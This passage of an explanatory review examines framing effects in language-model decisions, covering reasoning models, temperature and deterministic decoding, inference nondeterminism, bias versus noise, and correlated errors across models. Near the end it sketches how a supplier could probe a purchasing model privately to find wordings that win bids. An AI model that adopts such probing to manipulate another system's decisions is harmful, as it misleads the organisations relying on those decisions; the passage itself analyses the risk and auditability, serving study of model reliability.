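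Gosling and Moutier found the reverse in people, with a strong framing effect at high chances of winning and none at low ones, although Zhen and Yu found an effect at every level. The tasks were very different, since the models rated risk for somebody else and the students gambled with imaginary money. The models may also have reacted to the size of the number next to the bad outcome, which is 80% in the loss version when the chance of success is 20%. If so, models and people could both show a framing effect but be most vulnerable to it in different situations.

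### Newer models and broader surveys

The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of autumn 2026. The medical comparison used GPT-4, and the newest models in the basket game were o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models in the experiment by Ge and colleagues include GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. FRAMEBENCH-HPS, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chandramouli and Gernand used Claude Opus 5.5 to write their paraphrases but did not test it.

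Newer models might be less sensitive to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand cite research by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors on trick questions became more common as models grew and then mostly disappeared in later chat models. That improvement may not extend to framing because, unlike trick questions, most framing problems have no correct answer that a developer could train a model to give. FRAMEBENCH-HPS also doesn't show a steady improvement. GPT-5 changed its advice about half as often as GPT-4o-mini but slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model.

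Some researchers test many biases at once. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) also assessed bias in models in *The Bias is in the Details*. Surveys on this scale help compare models with one another and make it less likely that one unusual scenario decides the result. But they can show that models are more biased than people only if people take the same tests, and 30,000 tests are far more than any group of volunteers could answer.

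### Do reasoning models resist the frame?

Ge and colleagues describe reasoning models as insensitive to gain-loss framing, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their recommendation in about a third of the advice cases in FRAMEBENCH-HPS. Both experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict. Randomness can't fully explain it either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ran at a lower temperature for the advice cases, which should have made its answers steadier.

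The experiments varied different things, which explains part of the conflict between their results. Zhang and colleagues stated one probability in two ways, while Ge and colleagues turned wins into losses. A reasoning model can always pick the option with the better average outcome, whether a gamble involves wins or losses, and still respond differently when a user mentions a 60% chance of success rather than a 40% chance of failure.

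The two tasks also differ in whether the model can calculate an answer. In each of the three gambles, multiplying the amounts by the probabilities shows which option is better on average, and a model that does this can ignore the rest of the text. Calculation can't settle the advice cases, because they leave out some of what matters to the decision. For example, the user who might invest in a friend's startup mentions the chance of a positive outcome, but not how much they would gain or how badly they would miss the money. The model has to judge whether that chance is good enough, and the wording can influence its judgment. GPT-4's contrasting results on lung cancer and false positives fit this explanation.

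Another part of the experiment by Ge and colleagues also supports this explanation, though only indirectly, because it didn't test framing. They sometimes listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating the probabilities, so the model had to estimate the odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly chose the option with the highest average payoff. But nearly all of the smaller open reasoning models moved well away from that rule, which suggests that their consistency had depended on being given the probabilities.

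Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues allowed the answer "uncertain", and 98.1% of the changes they recorded were to or from that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.21% of cases, which is much more like the stable model in the other experiment. Removing the middle answer would not reduce its changes to 0.21%, though, because it would have to answer "yes" or "no" where it had said "uncertain", and some of those answers would probably differ between frames. Across all seven models, merging "uncertain" with one of the other answers still leaves between 11% and 22% of cases changed. The extra option therefore makes the effect look larger but can't account for all of it.

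The setting may also matter. The gambles used a template that mentioned no person, while every advice case involved somebody facing a serious decision. A model may treat a mention of failure as a sign that the user is worried and respond more cautiously, but neither experiment tested this. An experiment could test it by giving the same model the same numbers, once as its own choice and once as a user's request for advice.

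Other results also suggest that reasoning is not a general defence. In FRAMEBENCH-HPS, Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out a long chain of reasoning, had the lowest rate of change, but GPT-5 had the second highest. In the basket game, o3-mini, a reasoning model, accepted the default as often as the conversational models that accepted it most. Asking conversational models to explain their choices is not a reliable substitute for training either. In the gambles, a one-sentence explanation usually brought their choices closer to the average-payoff rule, but a mathematical explanation often undid part of the improvement.

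Reasoning models most likely resist framing when they can calculate the answer, but resist it much less when they have to weigh things that have no numbers attached. Testing this would require choices that are reworded without changing the outcomes. In some, one option would have a clearly better average outcome, and in others the options would tie exactly. Each choice would be presented with and without an "uncertain" option. Chandramouli and Gernand used tied choices of this kind, but they left out reasoning models, partly because Ge and colleagues had reported that such models were largely insensitive to framing.

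## Does deterministic decoding make a framing effect larger?

Deterministic decoding makes some framing gaps larger and hides others. It is also less common than it may seem, because developers can't choose it for at least one major model, and a model running at temperature zero can still give different answers to the same text.

### Which models can run at temperature zero?

Anyone who runs an open model on their own servers can set any temperature, but the provider of a commercial model decides which settings to allow. Developers have reported that GPT-5 does not accept a temperature of zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports the same restriction and measures how much it mattered for one task. GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times from the same prompt. Its overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of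 valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and providers can change these settings with each release, so an operator has to check every model separately. Chat apps usually have no temperature setting for users. If a product samples its answers, a framing effect changes how often each answer appears, much as it does in a group of people.

### Why temperature zero still varies

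Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. Because they round after each addition, the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, so adding a second 4 also leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

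Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of the additions changes mainly because of other people's requests. A server groups requests into batches to save time, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The rounding errors in one user's answer therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many people instead blame the processors, which carry out thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that this is not the main cause, because a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

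These tiny errors matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to a forum summary also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports that all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. A one-letter answer would probably have been the same every time.

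Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how often this affects the final answer. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions about following directions, but for only 50% of the college mathematics questions. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 98.4% and 25%. Accuracy on the same set of questions varied by up to 15% between runs. Longer outputs were less stable, which fits the idea that each extra token is another chance for a near-tie.

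Requiring all ten runs to agree is a much stricter test than same-frame disagreement, which compares only two. If a model gave its usual answer to each question 93% of the time, all ten runs would agree on about half of the questions, but any two runs would disagree on only about 13%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the newer models repeatedly at a nominal temperature of zero, the models' answers differed between runs 7.1% of the time.

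The variation can be removed, at some loss of speed. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs became fully repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and with it all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for SGLang, a program for serving open models. Each test ran Qwen3-8B 50 times while varying what else was in the batch. The normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs, and the deterministic mode always produced one.

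The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. An operator has to turn it on, so a server running at temperature zero may not be using it. This makes little practical difference for a one-word decision where one answer is clearly the most likely, but identical answers are much less certain when the decision follows several pages of reasoning.

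### How temperature changes the gap

Suppose decoding at temperature zero did work perfectly. When a model answers with a single token and only two answers are possible, the softmax formula gives its choice probability at any temperature. If it chooses the sure option with probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

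Lowering the temperature pushes every probability away from one half. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models. The first chooses the sure option 55% of the time under the gain wording and 45% under the loss wording, and the second chooses it 95% and 55% of the time.

| Temperature | First model (gain / loss) | Gap | Second model (gain / loss) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 45% | 10 | 95% / 55% | 40 |
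| 0.5 | 60% / 40% | 20 | 99.7% / 60% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 73% / 27% | 46 | 100% / 73% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 88% / 12% | 76 | 100% / 88% | 12 |
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 100 | 100% / 100% | 0 |

Changing the frame barely affects the first model's choices when it samples, but reverses its decision every time at temperature zero. The second model is four times as sensitive to the frame at temperature 1, yet makes the same choice under both frames at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the frame changes the decision only if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. An operator who tests the second model at temperature zero would therefore find no framing effect, but another small change to the prompt could push the 55% below one half, and the frame would then reverse the decision every time.

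Chandramouli and Gernand's results at temperature 1 show how much deterministic decoding could change the framing effect in real models. With no cards, the average probabilities for Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini were above one half in one frame and below it in the other. If each model had the same probabilities in every scenario, these four gaps of 60 to 79 points would all become 100 points at temperature zero. The gaps for GPT-4o (100% and 59%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (97% and 70%) would fall from 41 and 27 points to zero, because both of each model's probabilities are above one half.

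The probabilities differ between scenarios, so the averages can mislead. GPT-4o could average 59% by slightly favouring the safe option in every loss-worded scenario, or by choosing that option nearly always in some and almost never in others. In the second case, its gap would hardly change at temperature zero.

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved in roughly this all-or-nothing way, changing their advice almost every time on some cases and rarely on others. Greedy decoding would produce that pattern even if the wording had shifted the models' probabilities by similar, moderate amounts in every case. A flip rate measured at temperature zero therefore shows how many decisions the frame changed, but not how much it shifted the probabilities behind each one.

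### What happens to the average over many cases?

An operator with many cases cares about the total effect, which is less alarming. Suppose the sure option's lead over the gamble in the model's scores is spread evenly from −10 to +10 across 200 cases, and the loss wording lowers every lead by 1.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average framing gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Largest gap in any one case | 24 points | 100 points |
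| Same-frame disagreement | 10% | 0% |
| Flip rate between frames | 11% | 5% |

At temperature zero, the loss wording changes the decision only in the ten cases where the lead was between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it changes the probabilities slightly in many more cases, but the total shift is the same. The model's decisions differ between frames less often at temperature zero, because random sampling no longer adds differences to those caused by the wording.

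The average gap stays the same only because the leads are spread evenly. Greedy decoding makes the gap larger if the cases cluster around a tie, and smaller if one option is already much more probable in nearly every case. A model can give one option a much higher probability even when both are worth the same on average, as they often are in framing experiments. For example, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every gain-worded run when it had no cards, although the gamble was worth the same on average in some scenarios.

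Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that such cancelling out is possible. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Greedy decoding should help when the model's most probable answer is correct and hurt when it is not, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Alternatively, the most probable answer may have had a large lead on most questions. We can't infer from either explanation how such leads are distributed in a framing task.

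### Greedy tokens and probable decisions

The formula assumes that the model answers with a single token. If the model writes an explanation first, choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to its most probable decision.

A hypothetical model can open its answer in three ways. The first always leads to the gamble, and the other two always lead to the sure option.

| Opening | Leads to | Gain wording | Loss wording |
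|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble | 40% | 34% |
| Second | Sure option | 30% | 35% |
| Third | Sure option | 30% | 31% |

When this model samples, it chooses the sure option 60% of the time under the gain wording and 66% under the loss wording, a gap of 6 points. With greedy decoding it always takes the most probable opening, which leads to the gamble under the gain wording and the sure option under the loss wording. The decision reverses completely, even though the model chooses the sure option in most sampled runs under both wordings.

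This makes it hard to predict what a reasoning model would do at temperature zero from how often it chooses each option when it samples. Running the model many times and taking a majority vote comes closer to its most probable decision, but a vote exaggerates small differences. With 101 votes, an option that has a 55% chance on each run wins the vote about 84% of the time, so probabilities of 55% and 45% would produce a gap of nearly 70 points.

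### Large and small shifts in FRAGILE

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured both the decision and the probabilities behind it, so their results can show how often the threshold matters. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, has 24,070 base cases drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each base case has two options and a second version with the labels swapped.

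In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, a model first answered the original case ten times at temperature 0.7, with one token per answer, and the majority answer counted as its decision. It then answered a reframed version that favoured the other option. They used three kinds of reframing. "Value-tinted narration" rewrites the scenario to emphasize a value such as security. "Temporal slice" uses a short-term perspective for the option the model rejected and a long-term perspective for the one it chose. "Narrative vividness" makes the rejected option sound more concrete and immediate. As a baseline, they also paraphrased cases by translating them into another language and back.

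| Kind of reframing | Llama 3.1 8B (reframed / paraphrased) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Averaged over the three kinds, the flip rates were 28.6% for Llama, 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen. The abstract gives 28.6% as the overall average, but that is Llama's figure, and the three models together average 27.6%. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did, while value-tinted narration changed 15 to 26 percentage points more. Some of the flips under paraphrase are voting noise. An option with a 55% chance wins a vote of ten about 62% of the time if ties are broken at random, so two votes on the same text would disagree nearly half the time.

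These manipulations are broader than switching between gain and loss wordings, and some may change the facts. In one original scenario, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster. The value-tinted version calls the sacrifice "the one action" that will prevent it, which rules out alternatives that the original left open. A model that changes its decision may therefore be responding to new information. The language model that checked the rewrites gave this example the highest possible score.

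Hwang and colleagues then divided the flips by whether the two options' probabilities had shifted a lot or a little, with the cutoff at a distance of 0.3. They define distance in two ways, so the cutoff could mean a shift of 30 percentage points or of 15. Some of the distances they report are above 1, which is possible only under the definition that gives 15, so a large shift probably means 15 points or more.

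| Share of all cases | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed after a large shift | 20.8% | 23.1% |
| Decision changed after a small shift | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Decision unchanged despite a large shift | 12.7% | 16.9% |
| Decision unchanged, small shift | 65.4% | 50.8% |

The second row contains the flips that depend most on the threshold, where a small shift in probability changed the decision because the model was nearly undecided. They make up about 5% of Mistral's flips and 28% of Qwen's. The third row, which is larger for both models, contains the cases where the wording moved the probabilities substantially without changing the decision. Llama is missing from the table because its published split is inconsistent. Small shifts account for about a third of its flips in one version and three fifths in another.

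Small-shift flips partly reflect decisions so finely balanced that almost any rewording can change them, so the frame is not necessarily the cause. With Mistral, paraphrases produced more of these flips than any kind of reframing did. With Qwen, however, temporal and value-tinted wording produced considerably more than paraphrases did.

The same data allow a rough test of whether picking the majority answer makes the average effect larger. If the reported distances follow the second definition, half the average distance is the average change in an option's probability. This change can be compared with the flip rate, because a flipped decision counts as a change of 100 percentage points.

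| Kind of reframing | Mistral, average shift | Mistral, flip rate | Qwen, average shift | Qwen, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 30 points | 36% | 34 points | 47% |
| Temporal slice | 21 points | 23% | 22 points | 38% |
| Narrative vividness | 10 points | 9% | 14 points | 14% |

Taking the majority answer made the effect clearly larger for Qwen under two kinds of reframing and changed it much less in the other comparisons. Voting noise may account for part of the increase. No increase was close to the jump from 10 points to 100 in the worked example, because few cases were so near an even split.

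All three are small, older models that anyone can download, and a model that is more confident in its answers would have fewer decisions near the threshold. Hwang and colleagues also report flip rates for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where value-tinted narration again has the strongest effect and vividness the weakest. They report a flip rate of 86% for Llama 3.1 70B, but that is so far above the rate for every other model that it needs an independent check before anyone concludes that larger models are more fragile.

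### Arguments over deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output on every run should not be the default goal, and report four kinds of evidence. Models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail when it is paraphrased or reordered. Some abilities that emerge in larger models appear under sampling but not under greedy decoding. Reasoning methods that sample several solutions and compare them lose accuracy when every solution is the same. Rare dangerous outputs appear only in repeated sampling, and under deterministic decoding, an attack that works once works every time.

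The threshold calculation supports the first of these points. A greedy test cannot distinguish a model that chooses the sure option with probability 55% from one that chooses it with probability 99%, although the first is far easier to switch to the other option. But this argument is about testing, and an operator could sample many answers before release to find easily changed decisions, then use greedy decoding in the product.

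The point about reasoning applies to greedy decoding, which is only one way to make a model repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, because each request can carry a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The same text then gives the same answer unless the seed changes. An operator could sample several lines of reasoning, take a vote and reproduce the whole procedure later. Commercial services may promise less. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI offers a seed setting but describes the results only as "mostly consistent".

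A fixed seed doesn't necessarily enlarge the framing gap. Suppose a model chooses an option with 55% probability under one frame and 45% under the other, and the software uses the same random draw for both. The decision changes only if the draw falls between the two probabilities, which happens for 10% of seeds. With independent draws, the decisions would differ about half the time, mostly through chance, and with greedy decoding they would differ every time. If the operator gives each case its own seed, every decision is repeatable and the average gap stays at 10 points.

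Joshi and colleagues accept that repeatability is valuable for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything and some scientific audits. A patient or loan applicant who challenges an automated decision also has a better chance of finding out what caused it if someone can rerun the case with one detail changed and know that any difference came from that detail. Repeatability can also help in training. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model earned lower rewards over 100 steps when the software that generated its answers rounded numbers differently from the software that trained it.

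However, a repeatable decision can still depend on how the prompt is worded. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output ("bitwise determinism") from "semantic stability", where small changes to the input leave the meaning of the answer intact, and a server can have bitwise determinism without semantic stability.

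## What changes when one model makes many decisions?

People's mistakes tend to cancel out in a total, such as an insurer's yearly bill for claims, because they point in different directions, while a model that repeats itself makes the same mistake in every case. This is one argument for worrying about framing in models, but it is only partly right. People's mistakes don't cancel out for the individual claimants, and if 1,000 people all work from the same form, its wording can push their mistakes in the same direction too.

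### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, explain two kinds of error with the example of a shooting range. If a team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased. If they scatter widely around it, the team is noisy. For judgments that are numbers, bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The book combines them in an equation that Hai-Jew (2023) quotes in *Book review*:

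$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose an insurer needs repair estimates for 1,000 damaged houses, and can use human adjusters, whose errors are independent, or a model.

| | Bias | Noise | Typical error on one claim | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusters | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $63,000 |
| Model | −$1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The model's mean squared error is a quarter of the adjusters', yet its total is about 16 times further off, because the adjusters' errors mostly cancel in the insurer's accounts. But a homeowner who receives $3,000 too little gains nothing when a neighbour receives $3,000 too much, which is why the book says that different errors "add up; they do not cancel out".

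Noise between people can be very large. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, although the cases were assigned at random. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts valued the same company from the same accounts. On average, any two analysts' valuations differed by 44%. People also share biases. In Sibony's example, everyone underestimates how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen, though no two people give the same estimate.

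Removing noise can improve decisions. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes an algorithm that makes better bail decisions than judges, and attributes this to the algorithm being less biased and "not at all noisy". Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms prevent unequal treatment when they eliminate noise, though they can also perpetuate discrimination.

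This argument is weaker for language models than for a formula that reads a defendant's age and record from fixed fields. The formula always gives two people with the same facts the same score. A language model reads text, so even at temperature zero it may treat two such people differently if their descriptions use different words. A framing effect therefore causes bias when one template words every case the same way, and noise when the wording varies from case to case.

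The equation also needs a correct answer to measure errors against. If the options are tied, a tester can measure how much the decisions vary but can't tell which are errors.

### How errors add up when they share a cause

Many decisions are a choice between yes and no, so an operator will want to know how many of them are wrong. Suppose that each of $N$ decisions has a probability $q$ of being wrong, and that any two errors have a correlation of $r$. The expected number of errors is $Nq$, whatever the correlation. For the variance, each decision contributes $q(1-q)$, and each decision paired with each of the $N-1$ others contributes a further $r\,q(1-q)$. Adding these up gives

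$$\text{variance} = N q(1-q)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\,r\big]$$

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. For 1,000 decisions with a 20% error rate, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 200 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 90 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 200 | 400 |

In the last row, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 decisions are wrong and an 80% chance that none are. Much weaker correlations matter too, because 1,000 decisions contain nearly half a million pairs. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any two decisions, but it makes the standard deviation seven times larger.

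A shared frame can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose a programmer picks one of two wordings for a form, each equally likely, and every case then uses it. The error rate is 29% with one wording and 11% with the other. The average is still 20%, and the gap $g$ of 18 points creates a correlation of

$$r = \frac{(g/2)^2}{q(1-q)} = \frac{0.09^2}{0.16} \approx 0.05$$

The standard deviation is then about 90, and it would be the same if 1,000 different people each decided one case on that form, with the same two error rates. An 18-point gap is also realistic for people, since it is reasonable to expect gaps of 15 to 30 points on choices like the disease problem. So people's errors cancel out much better when their forms are worded differently than when they all use the same form.

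Repetition by itself isn't the problem either. If a model is wrong 29% of the time with one wording and 11% with another, the spread in total errors between wordings is the same whether it samples its answers or, at temperature zero, always gets the same cases wrong. Changing the temperature affects the total only if it changes those percentages, which can happen when many cases are close to a tie.

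The calculation assumes that the frame pushes the model away from the right answer in most cases. If the gamble is right in half of the cases and the sure option is right in the other half, wording that encourages gambling corrects some errors and causes others. The total number of errors may barely change, though different people are affected by them.

A model's errors may still be more correlated than people's, because its decisions share more than the frame. For example, a model that misunderstands an eligibility rule may misapply it in every case. Colleagues who learned the rule from the same manual can share a misunderstanding too, but an organization usually spreads its cases over several people. If ten officers decide 100 cases each, and errors have a correlation of 0.05 within each officer's cases and zero between officers, the standard deviation falls from 90 to 31. Using ten models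 would have the same benefit if errors were also uncorrelated between models.

A wide spread makes both unusually good and unusually bad results more likely, so it isn't always worse. It does harm when the damage grows faster than the number of errors. For example, a hospital with enough staff to recheck 200 wrong referrals may be unable to cope with 400.

### When many organizations use the same algorithm

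The same problem can arise across a whole market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

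In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own human ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use human rankings, the second firm chooses from its own separate ranking, which may put first a strong candidate the other firm overlooked.

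A small example shows how this can leave both firms worse off. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Errors in the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Human rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's do so 60% of the time.

| A firm's method | The other firm's method | Average value of the firm's hire |
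|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 6.21 |
| Algorithm | Human | 6.38 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 6.18 |
| Human | Algorithm | 6.14 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. So both adopt it and end up with slightly worse hires than if neither had.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and an algorithm that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would already leave both firms better off than human rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a loss can happen, but they don't show that it is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paper does not settle whether this holds in other models of monoculture.

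Even if the average hire is good, every employer may reject the same applicant. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it a systemic failure when a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate that would occur if the decisions were independent. If three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all use one model that makes the same errors, all three will wrongly reject 20%, and the measure is 25.

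Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. On three datasets used in fairness research, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model led to more uniform failures than retraining the whole model. The experiments used older models such as RoBERTa, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when companies use one large model with different prompts. These companies share the model's sensitivity to wording, but their prompts may be worded differently, so a frame that hurts an applicant at one company may be absent at another.

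Human employers can also reject the same people, particularly if they share a social prejudice, but the prejudice is stronger at some firms than at others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so a candidate who met prejudice at one firm had a better chance at many others.

### Would different models make different mistakes?

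An organization could try to reproduce this variety by using models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models really differ, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
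|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so any competent model is more likely to choose them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect this.

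*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar evidence. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was sometimes wrong on these. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

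When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the mistake may be in the official answer rather than in the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On some of these, every model chose the same answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, in which 20 language models rated real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% had none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have had none, since every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the exclusions were errors.

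The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and each person could accept only one job. Applicants who found work then got jobs they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model. The applicants that model ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them, and the firms they turned down hired somebody else. Applying many times helped more when the rankings were random. An applicant who sent 30 applications was then about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model. The firms did worst with one shared model, because they missed more of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, although these models' errors were more correlated than the errors of models picked at random.

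Framing problems, unlike exam questions and résumés, may have no correct answer. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, studied similarly open-ended tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. They compared 102 people with models from seven developers and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. The models weren't converging on the truth, because these tasks have no right answer.

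The closest evidence on risky choices comes from Ge and colleagues, who found correlations above 0.8 between models of the same type. The conversational group included models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, so switching vendors within that group may not change decisions much. Correlations between a conversational and a reasoning model were typically 0.6 or lower, which suggests that switching types would change decisions more.

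These figures compare how often the models chose each option, so they don't directly measure shared errors. The leading reasoning models may agree because they all correctly calculate the average payoff. That can't explain most of the agreement among the conversational models, whose choices matched one another much more closely than they matched the payoff rule. They must share some other tendency, possibly a preference for whichever option comes first. In the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, most of the changes under the loss wording were towards caution, across seven models from four companies. This suggests the models tend to shift in the same direction, but it doesn't show that they changed their advice on the same cases.

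### Who benefits from a predictable error?

Using target shooting as an example, Kahneman and colleagues observe that when a bias is consistent, we can predict where the next shot will land and look for a cause, such as a bent gunsight. Predicting the error and finding its cause both help someone correct it, but the prediction can also help someone exploit it.

A supplier might discover that a city's purchasing model is more likely to accept a bid that says "95% of deliveries arrive on time" than one that says "5% of deliveries arrive late". Human buyers might respond to that wording too, but some would ignore it. If the model runs at temperature zero and the server is fully repeatable, a bid that succeeds once will succeed every time. The supplier could reuse the wording in other bids or sell it to other companies. It wouldn't always work, because the rest of the text would be different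 and might include a stronger reason for rejection.

A supplier with access to the same model could also test wordings in private, which is rarely possible with a city's buyers. At temperature zero, one run of each wording shows which wins for a given bid. If the model samples and the two wordings win 60% and 50% of the time, the supplier needs nearly 400 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomness makes the weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it. This argument is based on how the systems work, and the studies described here don't document anyone exploiting a framing effect this way.

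A fault that appears on every run is also easy for an auditor to find and reproduce. A city can then correct its template for everyone at once and rerun its old cases to see which decisions would have been different. It can't do the same with a human buyer, who may not remember why they rejected a bid last spring and can't consider it again as if for the first time.

Repeating the same prompt won't reveal a bias, though. Kahneman and colleagues compare measuring scatter to looking at the back of a target, where a tight group of shots looks the same whether or not it hit the centre.

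Predictability makes a model easy to manipulate only when the model is responding to something that shouldn't matter. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula with four adjustable numbers to the choices their models made between gambles with stated odds. The formula's predictions correlated almost perfectly with GPT-5.1's choices, but at only 0.55 with GPT-4.1's. GPT-5.1 was predictable because it nearly always picked the gamble with the better average payoff, and a supplier could exploit that only by making a better offer.

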